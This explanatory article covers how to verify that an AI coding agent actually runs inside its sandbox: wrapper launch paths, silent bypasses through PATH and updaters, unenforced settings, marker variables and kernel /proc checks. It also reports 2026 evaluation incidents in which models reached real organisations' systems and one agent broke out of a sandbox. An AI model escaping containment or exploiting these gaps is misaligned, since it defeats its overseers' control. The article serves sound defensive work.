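# Verifying that an AI agent was launched through its sandbox

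## What does a sandbox wrapper do, and what has to be verified about it?

An AI coding agent is a program that sends a user's request to a language model and carries out the steps the model proposes. It reads and edits files, runs commands and fetches web pages, usually on the user's computer and with the user's access rights. Many agents ask for permission before a risky step. People who want a firmer limit run the agent in a sandbox, where the operating system or a virtual machine restricts what the agent can read, write and connect to. Often a second program, called the wrapper, sets up the sandbox and starts the agent inside it.

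The agent can run without the wrapper, though. If it is launched another way, it usually looks and works the same, but it can reach everything the user can reach. No error message appears, because the agent doesn't depend on the wrapper to run. Anyone who relies on the sandbox therefore needs a way to check that it is there, which requires knowing how a launch works.

### Processes, programs and limits

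A process is a running program. The kernel, the core of the operating system, records which user each process runs as and what limits apply to it. Each process also has environment variables, which are named text values that it can read and change. It normally passes them on to the programs it starts.

When a user types a command, the shell (the program that reads typed commands) searches the directories listed in the environment variable PATH, in order, and runs the first file with that name. If two programs named "claude" are in different directories on the list, the order determines which one starts. Typing the file's full location skips the search.

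On Linux and macOS, starting a program typically takes two steps. The shell has the kernel copy its process, and the copy then calls exec, which replaces the running program with the new one but keeps the process and most of its limits. Because those limits carry over, a wrapper can restrict a process and then call exec, so the agent runs under the restrictions from its first instruction.

Child processes inherit most of a sandbox's restrictions, and an ordinary program cannot lift them. Otherwise, a sandbox would do little to contain a coding agent, since the agent starts a build tool, which starts a compiler, which starts something else. But a process inherits restrictions from its parent, so if a background service outside the sandbox starts a process at the agent's request, that process gets the service's restrictions, not the agent's.

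Wrappers draw on a small set of mechanisms:

- Namespaces, a Linux feature, give a process its own view of some part of the system, such as the file tree, the list of processes or the network.
- Seccomp, also on Linux, filters the requests that a process may make of the kernel.
- Landlock lets an ordinary Linux process give up access to files, for itself and its children, without administrator rights.
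- Bubblewrap, whose command is bwrap, is a Linux tool that uses namespaces to start a program with a restricted view of the machine.
- Seatbelt is the sandbox framework built into macOS.
- A container gives a program its own file tree and namespaces but shares the host's kernel.
- A virtual machine simulates a whole computer and runs a kernel of its own.

A wrapper can be very short. The one in the blog post *Sandboxing AI agents in Linux* is a shell script that opens a settings file and then calls exec on bwrap with a list of options.

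### One launch, step by step

The open-source project claude-sandbox has a more elaborate wrapper. It runs Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a bubblewrap sandbox inside a dev container (a container that a code editor manages as a working environment). The wrapper is a single Bash script that the project calls the shadow. It has the agent's name and is located at /usr/local/bin/claude, while the real program is in a directory that is not on PATH.

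The claude-sandbox project had to move the real Claude program off PATH because Anthropic's installer puts it in a directory under the user's home and adds that directory to the front of PATH. Otherwise, the next shell the user opened would find the real program first and never reach the wrapper (claude-sandbox, *Relocate the real Claude binary off PATH so the shadow always wins*, 2026).

With the files in the right places, a launch follows the sequence in claude-sandbox's *Architecture*:

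1. The user types "claude". The shell searches PATH and finds the wrapper.
2. The wrapper looks at the environment variable IS_SANDBOX. A value of 1 means that the call comes from inside an existing sandbox, for instance from a script the agent is running. In that case the wrapper starts the real program directly and builds no second sandbox.
3. Otherwise it writes a fresh git configuration with the user's name and email address, reads its settings, works out which directory is the project workspace, and assembles the bwrap command.
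4. It starts a helper process in a new network namespace. The networking tool pasta connects that namespace to the internet, and the helper sets the routes so that traffic to private internal addresses goes nowhere, apart from devices the user has listed.
5. The helper calls exec on a standard utility that gives the session a terminal of its own, and this utility runs bwrap.
6. Bwrap builds the restricted view of the machine and executes the real program with IS_SANDBOX set to 1.

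This chain of lookups and program starts is called the launch path. IS_SANDBOX is a marker, a value the wrapper sets to signal entry into the sandbox.

To create the restricted view in the last step, bwrap first makes the whole file tree read-only and covers the home and temporary directories with empty ones. It then puts back a short list of items: the project workspace (with write access), Claude's own settings, some caches, and the credentials of the GitHub and GitLab command-line tools. A credential file in the home directory therefore stays hidden unless it lies under one of these items, even if nobody thought of it in advance.

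The wrapper reads the settings in step 3 from /etc, which the sandboxed agent can read but not change. It never takes them from the workspace, because a compromised session could write a settings file there that loosens the sandbox at the next launch.

Some wrappers have their own command name instead of taking over the agent's. Users of cco, for example, type "cco" where they would otherwise type "claude". The wrapper therefore doesn't have to come before the real program in PATH, but the protection depends on users remembering to type "cco", and a script that calls "claude" still runs the agent without the wrapper.

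### Around the whole agent, or around its commands

When launched through claude-sandbox, the entire agent runs inside the sandbox, along with anything it starts. Claude Code also has a built-in sandbox, which is off by default and covers much less. According to Anthropic, it applies to the shell commands Claude runs and the processes those commands start. It uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux.

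The agent process itself stays outside, and so do several other things:

- The built-in tools for reading and editing files and for fetching web pages follow the agent's permission rules. A path that the sandbox closes to shell commands is not thereby closed to the file-reading tool.
- Hooks, which are scripts that the agent program runs at set moments such as the start of a session, run with the user's full access.
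- Local MCP servers, which are helper programs that offer the agent extra tools, also run with full access.

Some shell commands also run outside the sandbox. Users can list commands to exclude, and when a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside it, subject to any approval the session's settings require. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the design as a privileged process outside the sandbox that determines whether to sandbox each command.

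To put all of this behind one boundary, Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or its sandbox runtime. The runtime is a separate package that wraps any process in the same Seatbelt or bubblewrap isolation. Anthropic considers the built-in sandbox, which covers only commands, insufficient by itself for fully unattended runs. claude-sandbox's *Threat model* recommends using both, with the wrapper protecting credentials and internal networks while the built-in sandbox restricts which internet domains a command can reach.

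This difference matters for verification because a check only gives information about the process it runs in or the one it examines. Suppose a hook tests at the start of each session whether it is running under restrictions. Under claude-sandbox, the hook runs inside the sandbox, so a negative result indicates a problem. Under the built-in sandbox, the hook always runs outside, so a correctly configured session gives the same negative result. Conversely, a test run as a shell command can find every restriction in place while an MCP server running alongside it has none.

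### Four claims inside "the agent is sandboxed"

People say "the agent is sandboxed" as if it were one fact. It contains at least four claims, and each can be false while others are true:

1. The wrapper ran.
2. The restrictions took effect.
3. The restrictions are the intended ones.
4. Every relevant process is under them.

The usual evidence that the wrapper ran is a marker, set as an environment variable. claude-sandbox's *The integrity guard* treats IS_SANDBOX=1 as the one essential assertion in its session check, on the ground that only the launcher sets it. The project has reason to check, since an automatic update of Claude Code once left the sandbox disabled for days without anyone noticing. But the marker shows only that something set the variable, and the kernel does not verify that it was the launcher.

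Verifying that the restrictions took effect requires checking the machine's actual state. claude-sandbox's *Locked-down defences* treats this separately from the marker. Its table lists each restriction with the bwrap option that produces it and the check that tests it. Check 01 covers only entry into the sandbox. Checks 02 to 16 cover the rest, including whether the process has lost its special privileges, has its own process namespace, and cannot see the host's secrets.

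The network restriction has no check of its own. The project argues that any fault there would make Claude fail on first use, so the user would notice it. That seems right for a fault that blocks too much, and the wrapper does refuse to launch when the networking tools are missing. But a fault that blocks too little would probably go unnoticed, because Claude's own connection would still work. The user can also turn the network restriction off on purpose, and the session then has the same IS_SANDBOX=1 as a fully restricted one.

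A process can be sandboxed under different rules from the ones the user wrote. If Anthropic's sandbox runtime finds no settings file in the default location and the user has not specified another, it still starts, using built-in rules that block the network and confine writes to a few directories. These rules are quite strict, but they do not include any further rules the user wrote, and Anthropic warns users not to take a clean start as proof that their settings loaded. Claude Code merges the lists of permitted and forbidden paths for its built-in command sandbox from several settings files, so reading any one file does not show which rules are in force.

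What counts as "intended" also depends on what the wrapper was designed to do, which may be less than a user assumes. claude-sandbox is designed to protect credentials on the host and to keep a hijacked session away from internal machines. It leaves the workspace readable, because the agent has to work there, and most of the internet reachable. It does not cover attacks on the kernel. The agent can therefore read a file of production passwords in the project directory even when every check passes, and the project tells users to keep such files elsewhere.

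The remaining claim, about coverage, can stop being true when a vendor redesigns a product. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, first ran entirely inside a virtual machine. Anthropic then found that any failure while the virtual machine was starting made the product unusable, so it moved the agent's main loop to the host. The code that the agent executes stayed inside, but local MCP servers also moved to the host, partly because some of them need to communicate with other programs there. Anthropic may well be right that moving the loop weakened security only minimally, since the virtual machine still controls the files and network connections of the code that runs in it. But the statement "Cowork's agent runs in a virtual machine" was accurate only for the first design, and a test of the virtual machine alone would give the same result for both designs.

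### The older principle

Computer security researchers have studied this problem since the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted a single computer to serve people with different security clearances at the same time and worried about malicious users with legitimate accounts. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the idea of a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely.

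Anderson concluded from the second requirement that if the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must also be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. His example was a Honeywell computer whose hardware kept each user's program within its own area of memory. Programs called on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that protection suspended. The operating system was therefore part of the security apparatus, but at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to verify. By the same reasoning, the hooks and MCP servers that run outside Claude Code's command sandbox are part of its security apparatus.

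Three years later Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, stated the related principle of complete mediation, which requires a check of authority on every access to every object. The principle covers initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, so it applies to launching an agent (initialization) and updating it (maintenance). They also advised scepticism towards designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. A marker fits that description, because the wrapper sets IS_SANDBOX once and later programs read the variable instead of examining the restrictions again.

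They also observe that mistakes that open an unwanted access path do not show up in normal use, because normal use seldom includes attempts to take such a path. A missing sandbox can go unnoticed for a long time for the same reason. An agent fixing a bug has no reason to open the user's private keys, so no one finds out whether the sandbox would block it.

claude-sandbox meets two of Anderson's requirements reasonably well. The wrapper is short enough to read in one sitting, though it relies on bwrap and on a Linux kernel vastly larger than the operating system Anderson objected to. Its settings and guard scripts are stored where the sandboxed agent cannot alter them. The requirement that the wrapper always be invoked is harder to meet. Once the agent is inside the sandbox, the kernel applies the restrictions to each attempt to open a file or a connection. But nothing in an ordinary Linux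 system requires a program named "claude" to start under bwrap, and the wrapper runs only because a search through a list of directories reaches it first. claude-sandbox is built to a weaker standard here, with a threat model that does not include the developer as an adversary. Its guard is designed to survive automatic updates and stray edits to settings, but not an owner with administrator rights who is determined to remove the sandbox.

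## How does an agent come to run outside its sandbox unnoticed?

An automatic update once switched off claude-sandbox's protection for days by making a search through PATH find the real Claude program before the wrapper.

### An update that put the real program back

On 12 May 2026, claude-sandbox began moving the real program off PATH after each installation. Anthropic's installer had put the program's original folder, ~/.local/bin, at the front of PATH, and that entry stayed. The entry was harmless as long as the folder held nothing called "claude", because the shell then continued to the wrapper in /usr/local/bin.

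Claude Code also updates itself, and this undid the arrangement in four steps:

1. A new version came out, and the updater created ~/.local/bin/claude again.
2. The user opened a new shell and typed "claude". If that shell's PATH listed ~/.local/bin before /usr/local/bin, the search ended at the new file.
3. The real program started directly, with no bubblewrap around it. It had access to the credentials, environment variables and personal configuration files that the wrapper would have hidden.
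4. The session looked normal and no warning appeared, so the user carried on working.

Whether the new copy of Claude runs instead of the wrapper depends on where its folder, ~/.local/bin, comes in PATH. claude-sandbox's *Sandbox internals* explains that, inside the sandbox, this folder is put at the end of PATH so that a file there cannot override a standard command. The new copy would also have been harmless outside the sandbox if the folder had been last in PATH there. Two shells on one machine can have different PATHs, because a shell reads its settings when it opens. A user who tested the launch in an old window might therefore have found the wrapper working while a new window bypassed it.

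Deleting the stray file would have helped only until the next release, since the updater creates it on every version change. claude-sandbox calls the failure self-entrenching, probably in part because an unwrapped session can write to the real home directory. In a wrapped session, the home directory is mostly an empty temporary one, so anything an updater writes to ~/.local/bin disappears when the session ends. In an unwrapped session, the updater's file remains, and the next shell finds it and starts another unwrapped session.

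The wrapper was intact, the project's installer had moved the program as designed, and the updater behaved as it does on every other machine. Tests of the wrapper's code would still have passed, because the problem was that the wrapper never ran. The project fixed this on 14 June by turning off the updater, so upgrading now requires rerunning the project's installer.

This is one small project's account of its own mishap, but the conflict behind it is general. A wrapper that takes over an agent's command name competes for that name with the agent's installer and updater, whose developers have no reason to know the wrapper exists.

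### Starts that never search PATH

Even a correctly ordered PATH has no effect when a program is started by its full path. Claude Code often starts copies of itself this way, and other software can start it too. Anthropic lists these routes in its documentation for companies that require every program on a workstation to start through a wrapper, which Anthropic calls a launcher. These companies can set CLAUDE_CODE_PROCESS_WRAPPER to the wrapper that Claude Code should use when it starts its own processes.

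| Route | What starts the process | Does the setting cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| The user types "claude" in a terminal | The shell, after a search of PATH | No, but a wrapper on PATH does |
| The background service and the sessions it hosts | Claude Code | Yes |
| Sessions that resume after a crash or an update | The background service | Yes |
| The restart that completes an update | Claude Code | Yes |
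| Sessions for Remote Control, and teammate agents in split panes | Claude Code | Yes, from version 2.1.210 |
| A claude-cli:// link | The link handler, in a new terminal | No |
| A session that combines the worktree and tmux options | The terminal multiplexer | No |
| The helper for the Chrome extension | The browser | No |

The background service is probably the most important route. It starts when a user first asks for a background session, keeps running after the user closes the terminal, and holds spare sessions ready. These sessions inherit the service's restrictions, so whether they are sandboxed depends on how the service was started. A user can therefore type "claude" and get a correctly sandboxed session while several unsandboxed ones run in the background.

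After a crash or an update, the session restarts as a new process. An administrator who inspected the original session can't tell from that inspection whether the new one is sandboxed.

In the last three rows, software outside Claude Code starts the process. A deep link opens a program instead of a web page, and Claude Code registers itself to handle links that begin with claude-cli://. A terminal multiplexer, such as tmux, runs several terminal sessions in one window and starts the programs in them itself. The browser starts the Chrome helper, a small program that lets Anthropic's extension exchange messages with software on the computer.

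Anthropic's remedy for deep links is a setting that stops Claude Code from registering as their handler. It works only if the administrator applies it before the user first runs Claude Code. If the handler is already registered, links will still open sessions. The documentation has no comparable remedy for the multiplexer or the browser helper.

For sessions that users start themselves, Anthropic recommends putting a script named "claude" in a directory that comes before the real program's directory on PATH. claude-sandbox used the same kind of arrangement and depended on the same ordering. Replacing the installed link would be sturdier in one respect, because the updater would then leave the file alone. Anthropic advises against it because the background service would at first start through both wrappers at once, and Claude Code would stop deleting its old versions.

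### Where the wrapper setting applies, and where it does nothing

When CLAUDE_CODE_PROCESS_WRAPPER names a script, Claude Code runs that script and passes it the full command for the process to start. The script sets up whatever is needed, such as a sandbox, and then calls exec on that command.

If the script cannot run, Claude Code refuses to start the process. It also refuses, and reports the reason, if it cannot interpret the setting's value.

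Other cases end with an unwrapped agent and little or no sign of it, Anthropic warns:

- On Windows, Claude Code ignores the setting, because the mechanism depends on exec and Windows has no equivalent. The only sign is a warning in the debug log.
- Versions before 2.1.208 ignore the setting.
- A second form of the setting, a key called processWrapper, needs version 2.1.210. Earlier versions treat it as an unknown key, apply no wrapper and report no error.
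- If the setting is in a project's own settings file, Claude Code ignores it on purpose. Otherwise anyone who could add a file to a shared repository could put a program of their choice in front of every Claude Code process on a colleague's machine.

Suppose an administrator sends the same policy to three laptops. One runs Linux with a current version of Claude Code, one runs Linux with version 2.1.207, and one runs Windows. Only the first starts its background sessions through the wrapper. Claude Code works as it did before on the other two, but the administrator's records list all three as having received the policy. Anthropic tells companies to count their Windows machines as unwrapped.

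The background service and any open sessions read the setting only when they start, so those already running when the policy arrives keep launching unwrapped processes until they restart. The first new session after the policy arrives automatically replaces an old unwrapped service, but if nobody opens a new session, the old service keeps running. Setting the variable in a shell is not enough either, because the service keeps running after the shell closes and never rereads its settings files.

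Claude Code's /status command shows the launch command that Claude Code has worked out from the setting, and warns if the running background service doesn't match it. An administrator can tell from this that the named script is in use, but not whether the script sets up a sandbox or just launches Claude Code without one.

A wrapper that protects credentials by filtering environment variables would break the sessions it started if an administrator plugged it into this setting without changes. Anthropic requires the script to pass on every environment variable it inherits, because Claude Code sends login tokens and the choice of model to its new processes that way. claude-sandbox instead clears the environment and lets through only an approved list of variables, since they often hold secrets that the agent should not see. Someone would have to add Claude Code's own variables to the approved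 list and keep the list current, or leave the background routes uncovered.

### Settings that are present but not in force

An agent can also start the right way and still lack protection, because the software that should enforce a rule never does. The rule is still in its file, so someone who checks the file won't see the problem.

Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) records several fixes for faults of this sort in Claude Code in April 2026. Claude Code had silently ignored the settings file if a permission rule's name matched a built-in JavaScript property, such as "toString". The fix for this appears in the notes for both 8 and 9 April. Until the 10 April release, Claude Code also ignored the whole file if it found even one hook name it didn't recognise, so a spelling mistake in one entry could switch off every other rule in the file.

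If the discarded file was the one that turned on Claude Code's built-in sandbox, commands would run without the sandbox. If the same file also contained a hook to check for the sandbox, that check would be gone too, and the user would get no warning.

Anthropic had improved one part of this on 7 April, when it added a warning banner to its VS Code extension. The banner appears when a settings file is invalid, so that users know their permission rules are not being applied.

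Some of the other April fixes concern protections that were only partly in force:

- Anthropic restored a block on Unix sockets, the channels through which programs on one machine talk to each other, for commands in the Linux sandbox. The helper program that applies the block had been missing from at least some builds.
- When an administrator withdrew a permission from managed settings, running copies of Claude Code went on honouring it until they restarted.
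- Commands that asked to run outside the built-in sandbox could do so without the approval prompt that users expected.
- The variable that turns off automatic updates did not fully work for copies installed through npm, a distribution service for JavaScript programs. The updater could still alter the link to the program.

The last of these is relevant to the updater case because claude-sandbox's remedy was to turn off updates. claude-sandbox uses Anthropic's own installer, so the npm fault should not have affected it. But before the 9 April fix, anyone who had turned off updates on an npm installation could have believed they were off while the updater was still changing which program "claude" started.

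A rule can also apply on one machine but not on another that runs the same agent. Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's servers don't read the policy file on an employee's computer, so a company has to deliver its policy for those sessions through Anthropic's server-managed settings. When the built-in sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands unsandboxed.

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines, has had the same weakness for years. An administrator can write a network policy that lists which connections a container may make. Kubernetes stores the policy, but a separate network plugin has to enforce it. If the cluster's plugin doesn't support network policies, Kubernetes still accepts and lists the policy, but nothing blocks the connections it forbids. An administrator can therefore see a policy that forbids internet access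 while the cluster's agents can still reach the internet.

### Security tests with an open connection

In 2026 several AI companies relied on isolation that didn't exist. Their models took part in tests run by Irregular, a company that builds simulated computer networks to measure how well AI models can attack them. Developers often switch off some of a model's safeguards for such tests to measure what it can do, so they depend on the test environment to keep the model away from real systems.

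In the cases that the companies attribute to misconfiguration, the connection to the internet was open. In other cases, such as the one OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, the agent broke out of a working sandbox.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) gives the fullest account. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the machines were connected to the internet. As a result, Claude reached the systems of three real organisations and treated them as part of the exercise.

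The earliest of these incidents dates from April. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to start looking on 23 July, and Anthropic had identified all three by the next day. The fault had gone unnoticed for about three months, and the connection may have been open for longer, since a run in which the model never tried the internet would have left little trace of it.

Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six that were involved in the incidents. Before July it had mostly relied on automated reviews of a sample of transcripts. A random sample of 1,000 of these runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Testing the connection directly would have been far more reliable, because the fault was in the environment whether or not a model used it. Anthropic concludes that careful checks of every internet path before the tests, together with live monitoring, would have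 helped expose the problem sooner.

The transcripts of five of the six runs show that the model eventually concluded it had reached a real system. But Anthropic did not find those passages until the July review, and the two affected organisations it had made contact with by then had not detected anything either.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, adds reasons why monitoring missed the problem. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The logs were also full of attacks that the models were supposed to carry out, and existing monitoring tools flagged most of those as suspicious too. These reasons reasonably explain why the behaviour was hard to spot, but they are a weaker excuse for the open connection, which Irregular could have looked for without reading any logs.

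Other companies had used the same test environment. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that its models had been told they had no internet access when they did, and that it learned of the incident from Irregular on 29 July. Anthropic had notified Irregular two days earlier, so OpenAI probably found out because of Anthropic's search.

Meta confirmed a similar incident in August. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that a misconfiguration by Irregular had "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet during evaluation". The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models* describes the details as scarce. The dates when the connection opened and when Meta found out are not public.

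Google's cases became public later still. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had reached the systems of three companies in May, during a test run by Irregular, according to a news report quoted on Simon Willison's weblog (2026). Google said the model stopped in each case once it had determined that the systems were real. Irregular had written in August that it timed its own account to follow public comments from all relevant customers, but Google had not come forward by then.

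It is unclear how the connection came to be open. Anthropic describes both a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. Irregular says that internet access was "unintentionally made available", but also argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic. It promises to agree each test's setup and assumptions with customers more clearly in future, which suggests that the two companies may have had different ideas of what the environment was supposed to allow. If so, an engineer at Irregular could have checked the environment against its specification and found nothing wrong.

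Outsiders cannot settle the matter from Irregular's account, which gives no dates and no total number of incidents. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that readers have no way to disprove anything in the account.

A test by the UK's AI Security Institute in the same month shows how much network monitoring can help. The institute had deliberately given models internet access, so isolation did not fail, but some models went beyond the limits it had intended. The test began on 25 July. According to OpenAI, security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour. Detection took three days, compared with roughly three months for Anthropic's earliest case.

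### The checks that followed

Irregular disabled the affected test, expanded its manual review of what models do, and said evaluations need to be systematically revalidated before each run. It has also cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them, Semafor reported, citing a person familiar with the matter.

A month after its first disclosure, Anthropic described its own changes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic had spent months tightening its internal security before the incidents, but says this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies.

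Anthropic has since built an automated classifier that monitors tests as they run. If a model unexpectedly gets internet access or tries aggressively to escape the environment, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation.

Monitors then searched transcripts from Anthropic's recent internal tests and found various other misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of. None had led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. Still, the open connection at Irregular is hard to dismiss as one contractor's isolated mistake. Anthropic was still working on the faults when it published the post on 31 August.

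Outside companies that test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now use a test environment that, by default, may connect only to the model. Someone must verify this configuration before every evaluation. These repeated checks can catch a setup that was correct when built but has since changed, which a single initial inspection would miss.

Anthropic also now wants test instructions to say "You should not access the internet" instead of saying that there is no access. If the isolation fails, the model still has an instruction to follow, and it no longer has a false statement from its developer as a reason to think a real website is part of the simulation.

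## What can a process learn about its own confinement?

A process can look for signs of a sandbox in its environment variables, which may contain a marker from the wrapper, and in the kernel's records, which show some of the limits on the process. A user can also ask a coding agent whether it is sandboxed. Each of these checks can indicate a sandbox that isn't there, so it is useful to know what result each would give without the sandbox.

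### Markers

claude-sandbox's marker, IS_SANDBOX=1, reaches every command the agent runs, as environment variables normally do. Any program in the session can therefore look it up, quickly and without special rights.

workmux, a tool that manages parallel working copies of a project in terminal windows, has a marker called WM_SANDBOX_GUEST. It tells the workmux program that it is inside a virtual machine or container, where it should send requests to the host instead of controlling the terminal windows directly. The code tests only whether the variable exists. Someone who sets it to 0, expecting to switch this behaviour off, will switch it on. claude-sandbox compares the value with 1 and so avoids the mistake.

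Markers are good at catching accidents. When the updater put the real Claude program back in front of claude-sandbox's wrapper, Claude launched without IS_SANDBOX because neither the shell nor the updater set it. Checking for the marker would have caught the problem in the first unwrapped session.

An environment variable that marks a process as sandboxed is weak evidence, because whoever starts the process can set it. A user can also set it by mistake. One line in a shell's startup file, perhaps copied from a forum to silence a warning, sets the variable for every program that shell starts.

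A marker can also stop matching the restrictions it stands for. The kernel applies a parent's restrictions to its children, but the program that starts a child chooses which variables to pass on, and some tools remove some of them. For example, pre-commit, which runs checks on code before a developer saves it to git, strips git's own variables before it calls git. According to claude-sandbox, this removes the redirect to its git configuration even though the sandbox is intact. A marker can be out of date too, because a program receives its variables when it starts. Docker, which makes container software, warns users of its sandboxes that a newly added variable reaches only sessions and agents started afterwards.

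A missing marker doesn't prove that there is no sandbox. Claude Code's hosted web version never sets IS_SANDBOX, even though it runs in a sandbox that Anthropic provides. claude-sandbox therefore skips its checks when another variable, CLAUDE_CODE_REMOTE, is "true". This exemption is only as reliable as any other check of an environment variable.

### When the wrapper and the check read the same marker

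The checks in claude-sandbox read IS_SANDBOX, the same variable the wrapper uses to avoid wrapping twice. If it is wrongly set to 1 outside the sandbox, the wrapper skips sandboxing and the checks still report success, so they miss a failure they should catch.

In a correct claude-sandbox installation, a stray marker would probably cause a visible error rather than a silent failure. According to claude-sandbox's launch diagram, when the wrapper finds the marker, it looks for the real program at a location that is normally filled only inside the sandbox. A silent failure therefore requires a second fault. The check at session start adds some protection because, after finding the marker, it also tests other things, such as the git configuration, but the gate that runs on every prompt checks only the marker.

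Three parts of the project check whether Claude is in the sandbox: the gate, the session-start check and a longer set of 18 checks that the user runs on demand. The claude-sandbox document *Keep the integrity-check surfaces separate and self-contained* (2026) explains that their code is kept separate so that each can be read on its own. This design allows the session-start check to fall behind the full list. An outdated test there would result in "at most a missed warning, not an open door", because the gate still blocks sessions that lack the marker.

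That reasoning holds for a launch like the updater's, where the marker is absent. Separate code also keeps a bug in one script from affecting the others. But all three begin with the same variable, so separating the code doesn't protect them from a wrong value in it.

One remedy is to base the wrapper's decision on something other than the marker. Sandlock, a Rust sandboxing library, has a function in *process.rs* that detects whether a process is already in a sandbox. It first checks a flag in the program's own memory, which works only if the same process set up the sandbox. It then looks for the line "Seccomp: 2" in the process's status from the kernel. This second check catches a sandbox that a different process set up, and a stray environment variable can't affect it. But the line can appear for other reasons, as can most of the facts the kernel reports.

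### What Linux reports about a process

Linux presents information about each process as text files in a directory called /proc. A process finds its own record at /proc/self/status. The kernel generates the text when the process reads it, so the record is current, and an ordinary program can't edit it. (The program that builds the sandbox does decide what appears at /proc, so the reader still has to trust that program.)

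The Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_status(5)* prints the record of an ordinary bash shell, which is a useful comparison for the fields below.

NoNewPrivs is 1 if a process can no longer gain rights by starting a new program, and 0 otherwise. The sudo command, for example, normally runs with administrator rights whoever starts it, but a value of 1 prevents this. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag*, any process can set the bit, its children inherit it, and nothing can unset it. Bubblewrap sets the bit before it starts the agent, so a value of 0 practically rules out a launch through bubblewrap. The bash shell in the manual has a value of 0.

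A value of 1 proves much less, because an unprivileged program must set the bit before it can install any seccomp filter. The bit also does not affect which files the process can read or which machines it can contact.

The Seccomp value is 0 if the process has no filter on its system calls (its requests to the kernel), 1 if it is in a strict mode, and 2 if it has at least one filter. A value of 2 does not indicate what the filter blocks or who installed it. Docker applies a default filter to containers that disables about 44 of more than 300 system calls. In DZone's *Hardening Docker Container Using Seccomp Security*, a shell in a container started with no security options prints "Seccomp: 2". Sandlock's function would therefore return "nested" in an ordinary Docker container even if no one had used Sandlock.

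Linux 5.9 and later also report the number of filters, as Seccomp_filters. A wrapper that adds one filter raises this count by one, so comparing the count before and after launch would distinguish the wrapper's filter from Docker's.

CapEff shows which capabilities a process can currently use. Linux divides the administrator's power into about 40 capabilities, and CapEff has one bit for each. All zeros means the process can use none of them. But the ordinary bash shell in the manual also has all zeros, since a normal user's programs don't have administrator powers. So an all-zero CapEff is evidence of confinement only if the process would otherwise have had capabilities.

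A related field, CapBnd, limits which capabilities the process could acquire. The network restriction in claude-sandbox nests one set of namespaces inside another, which makes CapBnd read as full even though CapEff is still zero. A check that required an empty CapBnd would therefore reject a correctly sandboxed session.

NSpid lists the process's identification numbers. A process inside nested process namespaces has a separate number in each one. The proposal that added the field, */proc/PID/status* (Chen, 2015), gives the example of a process numbered 21776 on the machine, 5 in a container and 1 in another container inside the first. The line reads "21776 5 1" when viewed from the machine and "5 1" when viewed from the first container.

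The manual used to explain this by where the reading process was. Fischer, in *proc.5*, corrected it: the list starts from the namespace of the process that mounted /proc. For a sandbox check this changes the expected answer:

- If a sandbox mounts a fresh /proc inside its new namespace, a process there normally sees one number. UT Austin's teaching slides show such a case, in which the shell appears as process 1.
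- If the sandbox reuses the /proc from outside, the process sees at least two numbers, the outer one and its own.

claude-sandbox reuses the outer /proc, because mounting a fresh one fails in the dev containers it is built for. Its check requires at least two numbers, and this works as intended. If another project copied the check but mounted a fresh /proc, the check would fail in a perfectly good sandbox. The reuse has a cost too, since the agent can see the process numbers and command lines of programs outside. The project accepts this because the kernel still refuses access to their memory and environment variables.

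Namespace identifiers are in a separate directory, /proc/self/ns. Each entry there is a link with a value such as "ipc:[4026531839]", where "ipc" is the type of namespace and the number identifies a particular one. Every process has these links, sandboxed or not, so their presence is not evidence of isolation. Comparing the links of two processes can provide evidence, because the processes are in the same namespace if the device and inode numbers of their links match, according to the Linux man-pages' *namespaces(7)*.

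### Landlock, AppArmor and macOS

Landlock gives a process no direct way to see that it is restricted. Salaün, Landlock's main developer, made this a design principle. He argued that programs that could see the sandbox might draw hasty conclusions and change their behaviour instead of trying to open a file and handling the refusal. Another developer on the mailing list called such behaviour an antipattern.

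That is sensible for ordinary applications, but it leaves little for a launch check to read. The sample code in the Linux kernel's *Landlock* documentation sets NoNewPrivs before applying the restrictions, so a process under Landlock will usually show a NoNewPrivs value of 1, as it would under many other tools.

The ChromeOS developers wanted to measure Landlock's use across their fleet of devices, so Oloumi (2023) proposed a file under /proc that would show whether Landlock covered a given process. Salaün asked about their exact needs and suggested a separate file system for inspecting Landlock sandboxes. In May, Oloumi (2023, in *lsm*) posted a revised proposal. A reviewer objected to the file's location and added that the responsible maintainer wanted to replace that whole family of files with a system call.

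The fleet measurement doesn't necessarily conflict with Salaün's principle, since an administrator's tool could read what the restricted program can't. As of June 2026, *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) explains how to check the kernel log for a message that Landlock is running. This shows that the machine supports Landlock, but not that any particular process is restricted by it.

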